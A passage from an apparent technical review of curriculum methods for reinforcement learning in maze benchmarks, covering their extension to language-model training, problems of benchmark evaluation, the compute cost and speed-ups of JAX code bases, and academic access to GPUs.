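These directions give the policy its route, so the 98.8% shows that it can follow a route safely at speed. A simple controller with no learning followed the same path at 1 metre per second and solved 96.8% of the mazes. At 2 metres per second it solved under 1%, because it couldn't slow down for corners. The trained policy could drive at up to 3 metres per second and had learned when to brake.

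Without the directions, the policy evidently couldn't find routes reliably. That doesn't quite prove it couldn't plan, because it had no map, and even a perfect planner has to explore an unfamiliar maze. But the policy received only the last three sensor readings, so it couldn't remember a dead end it had left a few seconds earlier. Giving it a recurrent memory instead of directions raised its success in mazes to 81.0%, though that version also used several different training settings.

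Rewarding progress along the planned path wasn't enough to teach route-finding either. The policy that solved 70.3% was trained with this reward but never saw the path. The mixed-training policy in the first experiment, which was rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, solved 76.7%.

A trial with a real robot shows the same weakness. In a small maze, the policy without recurrent memory entered a dead end, came out, drove back into it and never reached the goal. The version with memory tried two dead ends and then went to the goal. The trial used only one layout, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

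### From mazes to language models

Developers have applied some ideas from maze research to training language models. They often improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt maths or logic problems and rewarding correct answers. Each problem corresponds to a maze level, and the developers have to choose which problems the model practises on.

SFL inspired *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025). Before each training step, LILO samples four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the question.

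The reason to do this is more direct with language models than with maze agents. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for all answers to the same question. If four of eight answers are right, the average is 0.5, so the right answers score 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

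In five experiments with small models, the method reached the ordinary method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. As in mazes, the step count leaves out some of the computation. In one experiment with PPO, the extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps was about a twofold saving in time.

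Not everything carried over to language models. SFL reuses a set of selected levels for many updates. This made the language models overfit badly, so Foster and colleagues select new questions at every step. The method also barely improved a model that had already had a lot of this training. They also point out that a question such as "I just flipped a coin. Is it heads or tails?" would get a high learnability score although there is nothing to learn, and T-shaped mazes cause the same problem.

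Evidence from 2026 suggests that making new problems helps more than choosing among existing ones. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) used programs that generate puzzles with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question. Each combination of settings is a level. Their method keeps a store of levels, trains on high-regret ones and makes small changes to them, much as ACCEL does with mazes.

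The estimated regret on a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate if the model has solved it at least once, and zero if it hasn't. This estimate favours harder problems than learnability does. With eight attempts per problem, for example, the expected estimate is highest for problems the model solves about 26% of the time, while learnability is highest at 50%.

The table compares test accuracy, in per cent, with DR and with a version of PLR that replays levels from a fixed store.

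| Task and model | DR | PLR, fixed store | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzle), Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.7 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.8 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.0 | 27.5 | 34.7 |
| Dice probabilities, Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.4 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| Largest island in a grid, Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 45.2 | 52.0 | 73.7 |

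PLR beat DR in only three of the six settings, which fits the 2024 maze results, where replay had no clear advantage over a good implementation of DR. The full method won all six. On the dice task, adding fresh random levels to PLR's store gave 33.5%, while adding edited levels gave 62.5%. Part of that gain may come from the range of difficulty, because Faro and colleagues say editing produced levels harder than the starting ones. A similar difference, in the number of walls, gave PAIRED an unfair advantage over DR in 2020.

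Problems that a model never solves are still an obstacle. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked a model on 30 competition maths questions during ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from questions the model could already solve fairly often, while most of those it had failed in all 32 attempts before training stayed unsolved. Choosing problems by learnability or by this estimate of regret wouldn't help with those questions, since both scores are zero for them, but easier variants of the same questions might.

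### Can benchmarks rank methods at all?

Eugene Vinitsky, a co-author of the 2020 paper that introduced PAIRED, thinks the difficulty goes well beyond mazes. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that better algorithms may well exist, but researchers still rely on variants of PPO after a decade of work on alternatives because the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results.

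Most readers of a paper care about a benchmark score only as a sign of whether the method will work on their own problem. They can't learn this from the paper because nobody has specified that problem, so they remember the idea and ignore the results. They go on using PPO because it has already worked in games, robotics and language models. A new technique usually becomes standard only if it played a part in an impressive achievement, even if it would hurt performance on other tasks.

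Vinitsky doubts that reinforcement learning will find a shared challenge like the image datasets that guided computer vision, and instead proposes testing methods on a very large number of benchmarks and adopting changes that do better under a fixed ranking rule. Vinitsky concedes that this would be expensive, since even 50 training runs may not settle a comparison. Fast simulators would help, but they favour algorithms that need many simulated steps over those that spend their time on network updates. The benchmarks might also have little to do with the problems people care about.

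The maze results mostly support this argument. The ranking of methods has changed with the number of walls, the code base and the share of solvable levels, so a reader with a new task can't easily tell which published ranking applies to it.

A maze test that can't rank methods can still be useful for ruling some out before researchers turn to a task that needs much more compute. Suppose that 10 of 100 new methods would work on that task, and that the maze test passes nine of those 10 along with 27 of the other 90. Passing is weak evidence that a method would work, since only nine of the 36 that pass would. But the researchers have 64 fewer methods to test on the larger task, and they have lost only one that would have worked.

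Maze results are useful for ruling out methods only if good methods rarely fail in mazes, and the record is mixed. Results from the 2021 mazes would have ruled out PAIRED, which also failed in car racing. But Mediratta and colleagues later modified PAIRED and reported results comparable to those of replay methods in mazes, racing and walking, so the early failure was a reason to reject that version, not the whole approach. Results from the 2020 mazes would have ruled out DR, which later did about as well as the best methods. Anyone who dropped level editing because ACCEL barely beat DR in the 2024 mazes would have missed ACCEL's large gain on the dice task.

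A method's failure in mazes is a better reason to reject it for other tasks if we know what caused the failure and expect the same cause there. A worst-case adversary is rewarded for building impossible levels in any task that allows them. The failure of domain randomisation (DR) in 2020 probably had much to do with its sparse training mazes, so it is no reason to expect DR to fail on another task.

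## What does a maze result cost in compute, and why has the cost fallen?

Vinitsky's proposal to compare methods on many benchmarks would take many training runs, and until 2023 a single run in the maze suite took days. With *dcd*, the PyTorch code of 2021, one run on one GPU took from two and a half days to two and a half weeks, depending on the method. Newer code written with JAX, a Python library that compiles simulation and learning into one program for the GPU, cut the time to a few hours and later to about half an hour. Most of this gain is real, but some of the published speed-up factors also reflect a different network, a newer GPU or a shorter run.

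### The length of a standard run

The standard run has 30,000 updates, each using 256 steps from each of 32 parallel mazes, for a total of 245,760,000 environment steps. PPO makes five passes over each batch of 8,192 steps and changes the network's weights once per pass, or 150,000 times over the run.

The 32 mazes advance together, but the steps within each maze must run one after another. The run therefore consists of 256 × 30,000 = 7.68 million consecutive rounds, each with one step in every maze. The run's duration depends mostly on the time per round.

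Replay methods can need more environment steps while making fewer updates. Jiang estimates that a run of 20,000 updates takes about 350 million steps, and calls this large-scale compute for a conceptually simple task.

Cobbe and colleagues chose a similar budget for Procgen, 200 million steps per game on the hard setting. They admit the number is arbitrary, but it follows common practice in Atari research and keeps a run to about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-hours. For the easy setting they recommend 25 million steps, which take about 3 GPU-hours. A standard maze run is a little longer than a hard Procgen run and almost ten times as long as an easy one. Training one agent for each of Procgen's 16 games takes about 384 GPU-hours on the hard setting and 48 on the easy one.

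In the older code, a step in a small grid took longer than a step in a video game with colour images. The Procgen figures work out at about 2,300 steps a second, compared with about 1,100 for *dcd* with domain randomisation (DR). The GPUs may have differed, but Cobbe and colleagues had also written the Procgen games for speed, so that a single CPU could simulate thousands of steps a second.

### Running times before and after

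Jiang and colleagues timed *minimax* against *dcd* on the same type of GPU, an Nvidia V100. They trained ten agents per method for 30,000 updates each, with the same kind of recurrent network in both code bases.

| Method | *dcd*, hours per run | *minimax*, hours per run | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 63 | 3 | 20 |
| Robust PLR | 119 | 5 | 26 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 4 | 24 |
| PAIRED | 426 | 7 | 62 |
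| One run of each | 712 | 19 | 37 |
| Ten runs of each | 7,120 | 190 | 37 |

The speed-ups for single methods come from unrounded times, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the hours shown. On one GPU, the full comparison would take 297 days with *dcd* and eight days with *minimax*.

PAIRED accounts for 60% of the older total. It trains two students and a generator, and *minimax* saves extra time on it by running the students' episodes in parallel. Without PAIRED, the total for the other methods falls from 2,860 hours to 120, a factor of 24.

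### Seeds, tuning and money

Confirming a lead as small as ACCEL's over DR in JaxUED would require training about 44 agents per method. With *dcd*, that test would take more compute than the whole four-method comparison.

Tuning can take even more compute. Jiang and colleagues list six learning rates for *minimax*. Trying all six on four methods, with five agents per setting, would take 120 runs, three times as many as the final comparison. Rutherford and colleagues used 270 runs to tune ACCEL in JaxNav, testing 90 combinations of settings with three seeds each.

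The table prices these experiments at the maze speeds of the two code bases.

| Experiment | Runs | *dcd*, GPU-hours | *minimax*, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four methods, ten seeds each | 40 | 7,120 | 190 |
| DR against ACCEL, 44 seeds each | 88 | 7,348 | 308 |
| Six learning rates for four methods, five seeds each | 120 | 21,360 | 570 |
| ACCEL search of the size used in JaxNav | 270 | 28,080 | 1,080 |

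At *dcd*'s speed, the ACCEL search would take one GPU more than three years. In JaxNav, an ACCEL run took 42 minutes on an Nvidia L40S, a newer GPU, so 270 full-length runs would take about 190 hours. Rutherford and colleagues used the same search settings for MiniGrid, where a run took 29 minutes.

Even with fast code, an exhaustive hyperparameter search is impractical. Trying all 46,656 combinations listed for ACCEL in *minimax*, with five four-hour runs each, would take one GPU more than a century.

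GPU rental prices vary with the chip and the provider. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, the hours in the table equal the cost in dollars, so the old four-method comparison would cost $7,120 and the new one $190. At $3, they would cost $21,360 and $570. A newer GPU usually costs more to rent, but the difference in speed is so large that this hardly matters. In the MiniGrid experiments of Rutherford and colleagues, a DR run took 63 hours on a V100 with *dcd* and 28 minutes on an L40S. The L40S would have to cost about 134 times as much per hour for the two runs to cost the same.

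### Two processors taking turns

The older programs simulate the mazes on the CPU and train the network on the GPU. In a typical program, the network chooses an action for each of the 32 mazes, and the program copies the actions to the CPU. The CPU moves the agents, works out what each one now sees, and sends the observations back. This exchange happens in every round, or 7.68 million times in a standard run. The GPU is mostly idle while the CPU moves the agents, and the CPU waits during each network update.

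A GPU can do thousands of small calculations at once, but only if they all follow the same instructions. A JAX simulator therefore represents every maze as arrays of the same size. To move an agent forward, it calculates the position of the square ahead, checks whether that square is a wall, and keeps either the old position or the new one. It runs these same steps for every maze, whether or not the agent moves.

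The programmer writes this rule for one maze, and JAX converts it into a rule for a whole batch. A compiler then turns the simulator, the network and the PPO update into a single GPU program. Mazes, observations and actions can stay in the GPU's memory throughout a cycle of play and learning, which removes the exchange with the CPU in every round.

Jiang and colleagues measured how many steps per second each simulator ran on its own. Dividing the number of mazes by that speed gives the time for one round.

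| Mazes in parallel | MiniGrid, steps per second | *AMaze*, steps per second | MiniGrid, time per round | *AMaze*, time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 32 | 12,000 | 76,000 | 2.7 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 256 | 16,000 | 582,000 | 16 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 1,024 | 16,000 | 2,000,000 | 64 ms | 0.5 ms |

MiniGrid brings the CPU close to its limit when running 32 mazes at once, and any mazes beyond 256 are queued. *AMaze*, the JAX version, takes only about 1.5 times as long to run 1,024 mazes as to run one. With 1,024 mazes, it is 136 times as fast as MiniGrid, based on unrounded figures.

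This approach takes more programming effort. An ordinary shortest-route program can stop as soon as it reaches the goal, but a compiled GPU program works best with a fixed amount of calculation. *AMaze* therefore uses an algorithm based on matrix multiplication, which finds the distances between all pairs of squares at once. Somebody also has to rewrite each environment in JAX for it to benefit, and Rutherford and colleagues note that relatively few environments exist in that form.

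JAX can also train several agents with different seeds on one GPU by running the whole training loop for each seed in parallel. Jiang and colleagues advise against this for some methods, including Robust PLR. When JAX trains several of these agents together, it can't skip the learning step for batches that an agent only scores, so some of the compute saving is lost.

### Why whole runs sped up less than the simulator

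*AMaze* is 136 times as fast as MiniGrid with 1,024 mazes, but only 6.5 times as fast with the 32 used in the training runs. Whole runs with domain randomisation (DR) still became 20 times as fast, so the simulator can't be the main source of the gain.

Most of the time saved per round seems to have come from outside the simulation. A *dcd* run with DR took 63 hours for 7.68 million rounds, or 29.5 milliseconds per round, including a share of the network updates. Simulation took only 2.7 of those milliseconds if MiniGrid ran as fast inside the training program as it did on its own. In *minimax*, a round took about 1.5 milliseconds, of which simulation took 0.4.

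| Part of a round | *dcd* | *minimax* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating 32 mazes | 2.7 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.5 |
| Everything else | 26.9 ms | 1.1 ms | about 25 |
| Whole round | 29.5 ms | 1.5 ms | 20 |

"Everything else" covers choosing actions, copying data between processors, running the surrounding Python code and updating the network. The published times don't separate these, but they suggest that replacing only the simulator would have shortened a *dcd* run by about 8%, and that most of the gain came from compiling everything together.

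In the newer code, learning takes up most of the remaining time, judging by a rough estimate from JaxUED's running times. Coward and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, and DR took 1.5 hours for 30,000 batches, or 0.18 seconds per batch. Robust PLR learned from only about half of its batches and finished in 1.0 hour. If its learning batches also took 0.18 seconds each, the batches it only scored took about 0.06 seconds each. Learning would then account for two thirds of the time in a DR run, so even an instantaneous simulator could make the run at most 1.5 times as fast.

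Using 1,024 mazes in parallel would use the GPU more fully, but it would change the experiment because the standard budget of 245,760,000 steps would then provide fewer than 940 updates instead of 30,000. To keep 30,000 updates, researchers would have to simulate 32 times as many steps.

### Checking the headline claims

The *minimax* paper reports speed-ups of over 120 times, based on PAIRED running 125 times as fast in *minimax* as in *dcd*. The *minimax* run used an S5 network and the *dcd* run used an LSTM, so the comparison changes both the network and the software. With an LSTM in both, the four methods ran 20 to 62 times as fast in *minimax* as in *dcd*.

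An LSTM has to process a 256-step sequence one step at a time. S5 saves time by using a simpler calculation that can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so it covers 256 steps in eight rounds. PAIRED benefited by far the most, with its speedup rising from 62x to 125x. DR's speedup rose from 20x to 28x, while those of Robust PLR and ACCEL barely changed.

Jiang and colleagues also write that experiments that took more than 100 hours now finish in under 3. By their own times, this is true only of new versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL that use S5. The new versions score new mazes and replay old ones in parallel instead of in turn. They take about two and a half hours with S5 and a little over three with an LSTM, while the original versions take more than four.

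The paper's abstract says that the old experiments often required several weeks of training, while its introduction says that they could take up to one week. The measured times explain most of the difference. DR, ACCEL and Robust PLR took between 2.6 and 5 days per run. PAIRED was the only method that took longer than a week, and even it took only about two and a half weeks (almost 18 days).

Coward and colleagues claim that JaxUED is on the order of 100 times faster than *dcd*. They compared their own runs on an Nvidia A40 with published *dcd* times on a V100, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair. The hardware difference favours JaxUED by an unknown amount, but the JaxUED times also include regular tests and animated recordings of the agent, which slow a run down.

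The runs also differed in length. Coward and colleagues halved the *dcd* time for PAIRED because *dcd* had simulated twice as many steps, but they did not adjust the times for Robust PLR and ACCEL. If the *dcd* runs made 30,000 updates with the usual settings, Robust PLR simulated about 492 million steps and ACCEL about 553 million, roughly twice as many as in JaxUED.

| Method | *dcd*, hours | JaxUED, hours | Speed-up from these times | Speed-up for equal numbers of steps |
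|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 63 | 1.5 | 42 | 42 |
| Robust PLR | 119 | 1.0 | 119 | about 60 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 1.0 | 104 | about 46 |
| PAIRED | 213 (halved) | 1.7 | 125 | 125 |

With equal numbers of steps, only PAIRED still reaches a 100-fold speedup. The exaggeration has little practical effect, because a researcher who moved from *dcd* to JaxUED and bought a newer GPU would still save at least 97% of the running time. It matters more for working out how much of the speedup came from the software. The *minimax* comparison is better evidence for that because it uses a single type of GPU.

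### Old speeds in new experiments

Maze experiments are still slow in some recent work. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces PATH, which trains the agent on sequences of mazes, each with a few more walls than the last. Each maze run used a V100 GPU and stopped after 20,000 updates. A run took about 50 hours with the DR baseline and about 100 with the PLR or ACCEL baseline. Liu and Chen trained five agents per method, so the three baselines alone took about 1,250 GPU-hours.

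Steps per second make it possible to compare runs of different lengths. The figures below are for DR.

| Experiment | GPU | Mazes in parallel | Time per run | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dcd*, timed in 2023 | V100 | 32 | 63 hours | 1,100 |
| *minimax*, 2023 | V100 | 32 | 3 hours | 22,000 |
| JaxUED, 2024 | A40 | 32 | 1.5 hours | 46,000 |
| Rutherford and colleagues, 2024 | L40S | 256 | 28 minutes | 174,000 |
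| Liu and Chen, 2026 | V100 | 32 | 50 hours | 900 |

Liu and Chen's DR runs were slightly slower per step than those in *dcd*. Each run would have taken about two hours at the speed of *minimax* on the same type of GPU. Liu and Chen took their PPO settings and baselines from the 2022 ACCEL experiments, which used code built on *dcd*. They also tested PATH on a simulated two-legged robot from those experiments, where runs took 60 to 160 hours on an A40. A faster maze simulator would not shorten the robot runs, so a group that needs both tasks may prefer to keep one older code base.

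For the fastest result in the table, Rutherford and colleagues used a newer GPU, eight times as many parallel mazes and a different network, and they did no logging during the timed runs. Their results don't show how much each change contributed to the speed.

### Cheaper steps and larger experiments

Researchers have used part of the saved compute to simulate more. SFL relies on this extra simulation to find mazes the agent solves only sometimes, which it then trains on. With its MiniGrid settings, each search takes 25,000 × 2,000 = 50 million steps, while the 100 updates between searches use 6.6 million in total.

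The search accounts for 88% of all the steps but takes only 2.2 of every 37.9 seconds, so a search step takes less than a hundredth of the time of a training step. Rutherford and colleagues say the search is fast because the program doesn't have to calculate how to change the network during it, and because running 25,000 mazes in parallel takes about as long as running hundreds. A full SFL run took 28.5 minutes, compared with 28 for DR.

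The number of steps is thus no longer a good measure of how much compute an experiment uses. SFL simulated more than eight times as many steps as DR but used almost the same amount of compute. The same search would have been impractical with *dcd*. At MiniGrid's top speed of 16,000 steps a second, simulating 50 million steps takes 52 minutes, and a full run needs 45 such searches.

Faster simulation has also made more thorough testing practical. The test on each agent's worst random mazes begins with ten attempts at each of 10,000 mazes, or up to 25 million steps. Simulating these steps takes up to 26 minutes per agent at MiniGrid's top speed and up to about 12 seconds at *AMaze*'s, excluding the time the network needs to choose actions.

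Larger batches can also raise scores. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with 32 to 2,048 parallel mazes, adjusting the learning rate for each batch size. Average solved rates on the test suite were significantly higher with 2,048 mazes than with 32, which they relate to less noisy updates. Each update averages what the agent learned over the whole batch, so with 64 times as many independent mazes, the random error in that average should be about an eighth as large.

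Agents trained with larger batches tended to need fewer updates but more steps in total to reach a given solved rate on three validation mazes. One update with 2,048 mazes uses 524,288 steps, so 30,000 such updates would use 15.7 billion. A single DR run of that length would take 168 days at *dcd*'s speed. *AMaze* could simulate the steps in a little over two hours at 2 million a second, although the network updates would add to that.

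A method can therefore beat an older published score just by training on more mazes at once. Rutherford and colleagues used 256 parallel mazes for every method in MiniGrid, so their comparison is fair in this respect, but their solved rates are not directly comparable with results from 32 mazes. Rerunning the older baselines with 256 mazes would fix that. At half an hour per run, training ten new DR agents would take about five hours on one GPU.

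## Which laboratories can afford to test these results?

A university group with four GPUs can train ten agents with each of the four main methods in about two days using *minimax*, compared with two and a half months using *dcd*. So an ordinary academic group can now run most of the published comparisons, which it couldn't do when the field's main claims first appeared. Larger and more realistic worlds are still expensive, and outsiders can't run some of them at all.

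### What academics have to work with

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days*, the source of the most quoted figures on academic hardware. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time on one experiment. Some of the better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting GPUs in the cloud, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines 3 out of 5 or lower.

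The survey's fifty respondents answered a call on Twitter and Slack, so they are not a representative sample. Allen and Taufer (2026) still used its figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026, and a much larger study found a similar number. That study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked at conference papers on large general-purpose models such as language models. The accepted papers that reported their hardware used a median of four GPUs, which is probably an underestimate. Hao and colleagues could check the published number with the first author for 140 papers, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper said, in some cases for experiments they left out. Published maze times have the same gap, since they usually cover the final runs and not the tuning.

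Some governments also give researchers time on public supercomputers. In the UK, the Gateway route offers first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to the guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

The table shows how many full maze comparisons each of these allotments would allow, with four methods per comparison and ten agents per method. The figures are based on reading "days" as five days and "weeks" as three weeks.

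| Allotment | GPU-hours | Full comparisons with *dcd* | Full comparisons with *minimax* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs for five days | 480 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Sixteen GPUs for five days | 1,920 | 0.27 | 10 |
| Four GPUs for three weeks | 2,016 | 0.28 | 11 |
| UK Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 | 53 |

The maze times behind these figures come from V100s, and most academics now have something newer. A newer GPU helps *minimax* more than *dcd*, which spends much of its time waiting for the CPU. But a group with enough CPU cores and memory could run several *dcd* agents on one GPU, so *dcd* may be somewhat more affordable than its column suggests.

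The length of a single run also limits what a group can train, and total GPU-hours don't show this. In five days, four GPUs can train four agents with *dcd*, one per GPU, using domain randomisation (DR), Robust PLR or ACCEL. A PAIRED run takes almost 18 days, so the group could finish it only if it could save the run and resume later. With *minimax*, the same four GPUs could train about 160 DR agents or 68 PAIRED agents in five days.

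More hardware would not have removed this limit, because the steps within a run have to follow one another. Harvard's Kempner Institute has a cluster of roughly 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The full comparison needs 40 runs, so it could use only 40 of those GPUs. It would still take almost 18 days with *dcd*, the length of one PAIRED run, compared with about seven hours with *minimax*.

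Maze experiments also suit poor laboratories because every run fits on a single GPU. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their cluster couldn't spread one job over several machines, which seriously hinders training a large language model but doesn't affect maze experiments. The same researchers calculated that a single training run of Pythia-1B, a small language model from 2023, takes 18 days on four A100s, or 1,728 GPU-hours. An older V100 could run nine full maze comparisons in the same number of hours.

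### Public machines, and the people to use them

National computing schemes matter more for larger experiments than for mazes, and access to them is uneven. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an official evaluation of the British machines, in which 43 universities accounted for 414 projects. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs that demand was starting to strain it.

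In the United States, Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of the national machines between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. ACCESS, the programme that handles requests for these machines, approves small ones quickly, but the award that funds it ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer also point out that applying takes staff time, which is scarcest at institutions with heavy teaching loads and few administrators. A group that needs 190 GPU-hours can often avoid applying by using its own machine. One professor in the 2024 survey worked at a liberal arts college with no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s, which would be enough for most of the maze comparisons in JAX.

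Computing time may not be the main constraint. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that access to compute was not their primary or only constraint. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor. That fits the recent history of the maze suite, where the hard part of checking a result has been finding mistakes in the code. For example, the first release of *minimax* contained a bug that a bigger GPU would not have helped anyone find.

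### Who produced the results

Companies took part in most of the early work, while the 2024 reruns came from a university.

| Work | Authors' institutions | GPU in the published timings |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED (2020) | UC Berkeley, Google Research | V100, in a later rerun with *dcd* |
| Robust PLR and *dcd* (2021) | Led by Meta staff | V100, timed in 2023 |
| *minimax* (2023) | Meta, UC Berkeley, University College London | V100 |
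| JaxUED (2024) | University of Oxford | A40 |
| SFL (2024) | University of Oxford | L40S |

Dennis and colleagues put the PAIRED code in Google's public research repository, and Meta released *minimax* under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. An outsider in 2021 could read the published methods and code but might not have been able to run the code ten times. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this when they called the earlier computing requirements "especially taxing" for academic laboratories short of GPUs.

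The table also shows how few people have checked these results. Michael Dennis led the PAIRED paper and co-wrote *minimax*. Minqi Jiang led both *dcd* and *minimax*, and Michael Beukman worked on both JaxUED and SFL. People who know a method well are likely to rerun it competently, and these researchers have published results that count against their own earlier claims, such as the different wall limits in the PAIRED comparison. But a group with no competing method of its own would have less reason to tune one method more carefully than another, and it would now need only a few days on a few GPUs.

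### Did cheap reruns reveal how good random mazes are?

The order of events suggests that long run times delayed the testing of these results. When runs took days, papers reported that designed curricula worked better than random mazes. In 2024, soon after *minimax* had made runs much faster, Coward and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two.

Computing time must have mattered to that experiment. Its average scores at both wall limits come from 70 agents, excluding those trained with ordinary PLR, which has no published *dcd* time. Training these agents takes about 94 GPU-hours at the JaxUED speeds. The same number of environment steps would have taken about 7,200 GPU-hours at *dcd*'s speed, or ten months on one GPU. A small university group would be unlikely to use that much GPU time on a baseline generally considered weak.

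Even so, fast runs were neither necessary nor sufficient. Experiments with the slow code showed part of the result in 2021, when DR beat PAIRED once both could place 50 walls. Testing only whether Robust PLR beats DR never required 7,200 GPU-hours. Training ten agents with each method takes 1,820 GPU-hours in total with *dcd*, which just fits into the three weeks on four GPUs that some academics have. Jiang and colleagues evidently had enough compute for such a comparison in 2021, because they trained ten agents per method.

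The stronger evidence that speed alone does not expose a strong baseline comes from *minimax*. It was fast and trained ten agents per method, yet DR still came last, far behind Robust PLR. The training code changed between *minimax* and JaxUED, including its treatment of unfinished episodes, and somebody had to decide to write separate code for the baseline.

We can conclude only that cheap runs made a careful second look affordable. They may also have made it more likely, since researchers will try things that take a day but don't seem worth a month. Khandelwal and colleagues cite a similar case from computer vision, where training is much more expensive. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, to one part of its training objective. About three years passed before controlled experiments showed that they had given that part too much credit.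 Khandelwal and colleagues blame the delay partly on the cost of such experiments. That explanation is plausible for both CLIP and mazes, but we don't know what would have happened in either case if the experiments had been cheap from the start.

### The labour of rewriting an environment

Somebody has to write a fast simulator before laboratories can use it, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes that work for Atari games. The usual Atari benchmark emulates the console on a CPU and runs the original game files, so the researchers had no source code to translate. They rebuilt each game's movement, collisions, scoring and ending by hand as JAX array operations. Students at the Technical University of Darmstadt did some of this work in a practical course. The release covers more than 45 games, short of the usual 57, and the researchers call the approach "substantially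 more labor-intensive" than wrapping an emulator.

AI agents did part of the checking. One read the original manuals and documentation and wrote a specification of each game, with its actions, objects, collisions and rewards. Another compared the new code with the specification and flagged anything missing or added. Human experts then verified the flagged code and played the two versions side by side. The researchers also compared the learning curves of agents trained on each version.

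This shows that coding agents can help with a port, though not how many hours they saved. The saving will probably grow as agents improve, because an agent copying a small game can repeatedly test its version against the working original. Checking the port may then take more work than writing it. Delfosse and colleagues accept learning curves that look similar and end at scores of the same order of magnitude, and do not promise an exact copy. That may be good enough for studying Atari agents in general, but it would not be for the maze suite, where the methods differ by a few percentage points. DR's score on the same test mazes has already differed by 0.14 between two JAX code bases.

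An agent that learns from JAXtari's images completes 100 million steps in under an hour on one A100 GPU, while the standard software takes several hours.

### Seeing in the first person

Researchers had moved grid worlds and board games to JAX years before they moved first-person worlds, which need a graphics engine as well as game rules. *JAXenstein* (Tao and Konidaris, 2026) filled part of this gap by copying the rendering method of Wolfenstein 3D, a shooting game from 1992. For each column of the image, the program sends a ray from the agent's position. The ray jumps from one tile boundary to the next until it meets a wall, and the program uses the distance travelled to draw that column. A ray in a tiled world needs only a few jumps, so this method is much faster than general three-dimensional graphics.

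On a single CPU core, JAXenstein ran about six times as fast as ViZDoom, the Doom-based simulator that many navigation studies use. Part of the difference arises because JAXenstein draws small images directly, while ViZDoom draws larger ones and then shrinks them. Without the shrinking step, JAXenstein was about three times as fast. Tao and Konidaris timed everything on one desktop with an RTX 3090, the sort of machine many academics have.

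JAXenstein can turn any maze written as text characters into a first-person world, so it could in principle convert the whole MiniGrid suite. Training on the converted mazes would cost more, though, because the network would have to process a larger input at every step. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, about 84 times as many as the 7 by 7 MiniGrid view. Learning already takes more time than simulation in the fast maze code, and a faster graphics engine would not shorten the learning. JAXtari's agents run faster when they receive a list of objects instead of an image, taking under 17 minutes for 100 million steps, although those runs also used four times as many parallel games.

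The agents don't yet learn much, which is a harder problem. Tao and Konidaris tried PPO with memory, alone and with two methods that reward exploration, and all three versions did poorly in the easiest maze the pair had copied from DeepMind Lab. Comparing training curricula in these mazes would mostly produce ties near zero, as it would in Avalon. The engine also requires flat maps made of tiles, which rules out stairs, jumps and differences in height.

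### Long games and closed worlds

Some environments are fast but need a very large number of steps. Craftax is a JAX game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through a dungeon. It has 67 achievements, and an episode can last 100,000 steps, 400 times the usual limit in a maze. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, measured how much an agent could achieve by luck. Over 1,000 episodes, an untrained network unlocked only 14 of the achievements and entered the dungeon about four times.

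Cornelisse then trained an agent with PPO and an LSTM, the same combination that most maze researchers use, for 20 billion steps. It reached the sixth dungeon level and 71% of the maximum return. That one run is as long as 81 standard maze runs. For a sense of scale, here is how long 20 billion steps would take at the speeds of three maze experiments with DR:

| Code and GPU | Steps per second | Time for 20 billion steps |
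|---|---|---|
| *dcd*, V100 | 1,100 | 210 days |
| *minimax*, V100 | 22,000 | 11 days |
| Rutherford and colleagues, L40S | 174,000 | 32 hours |

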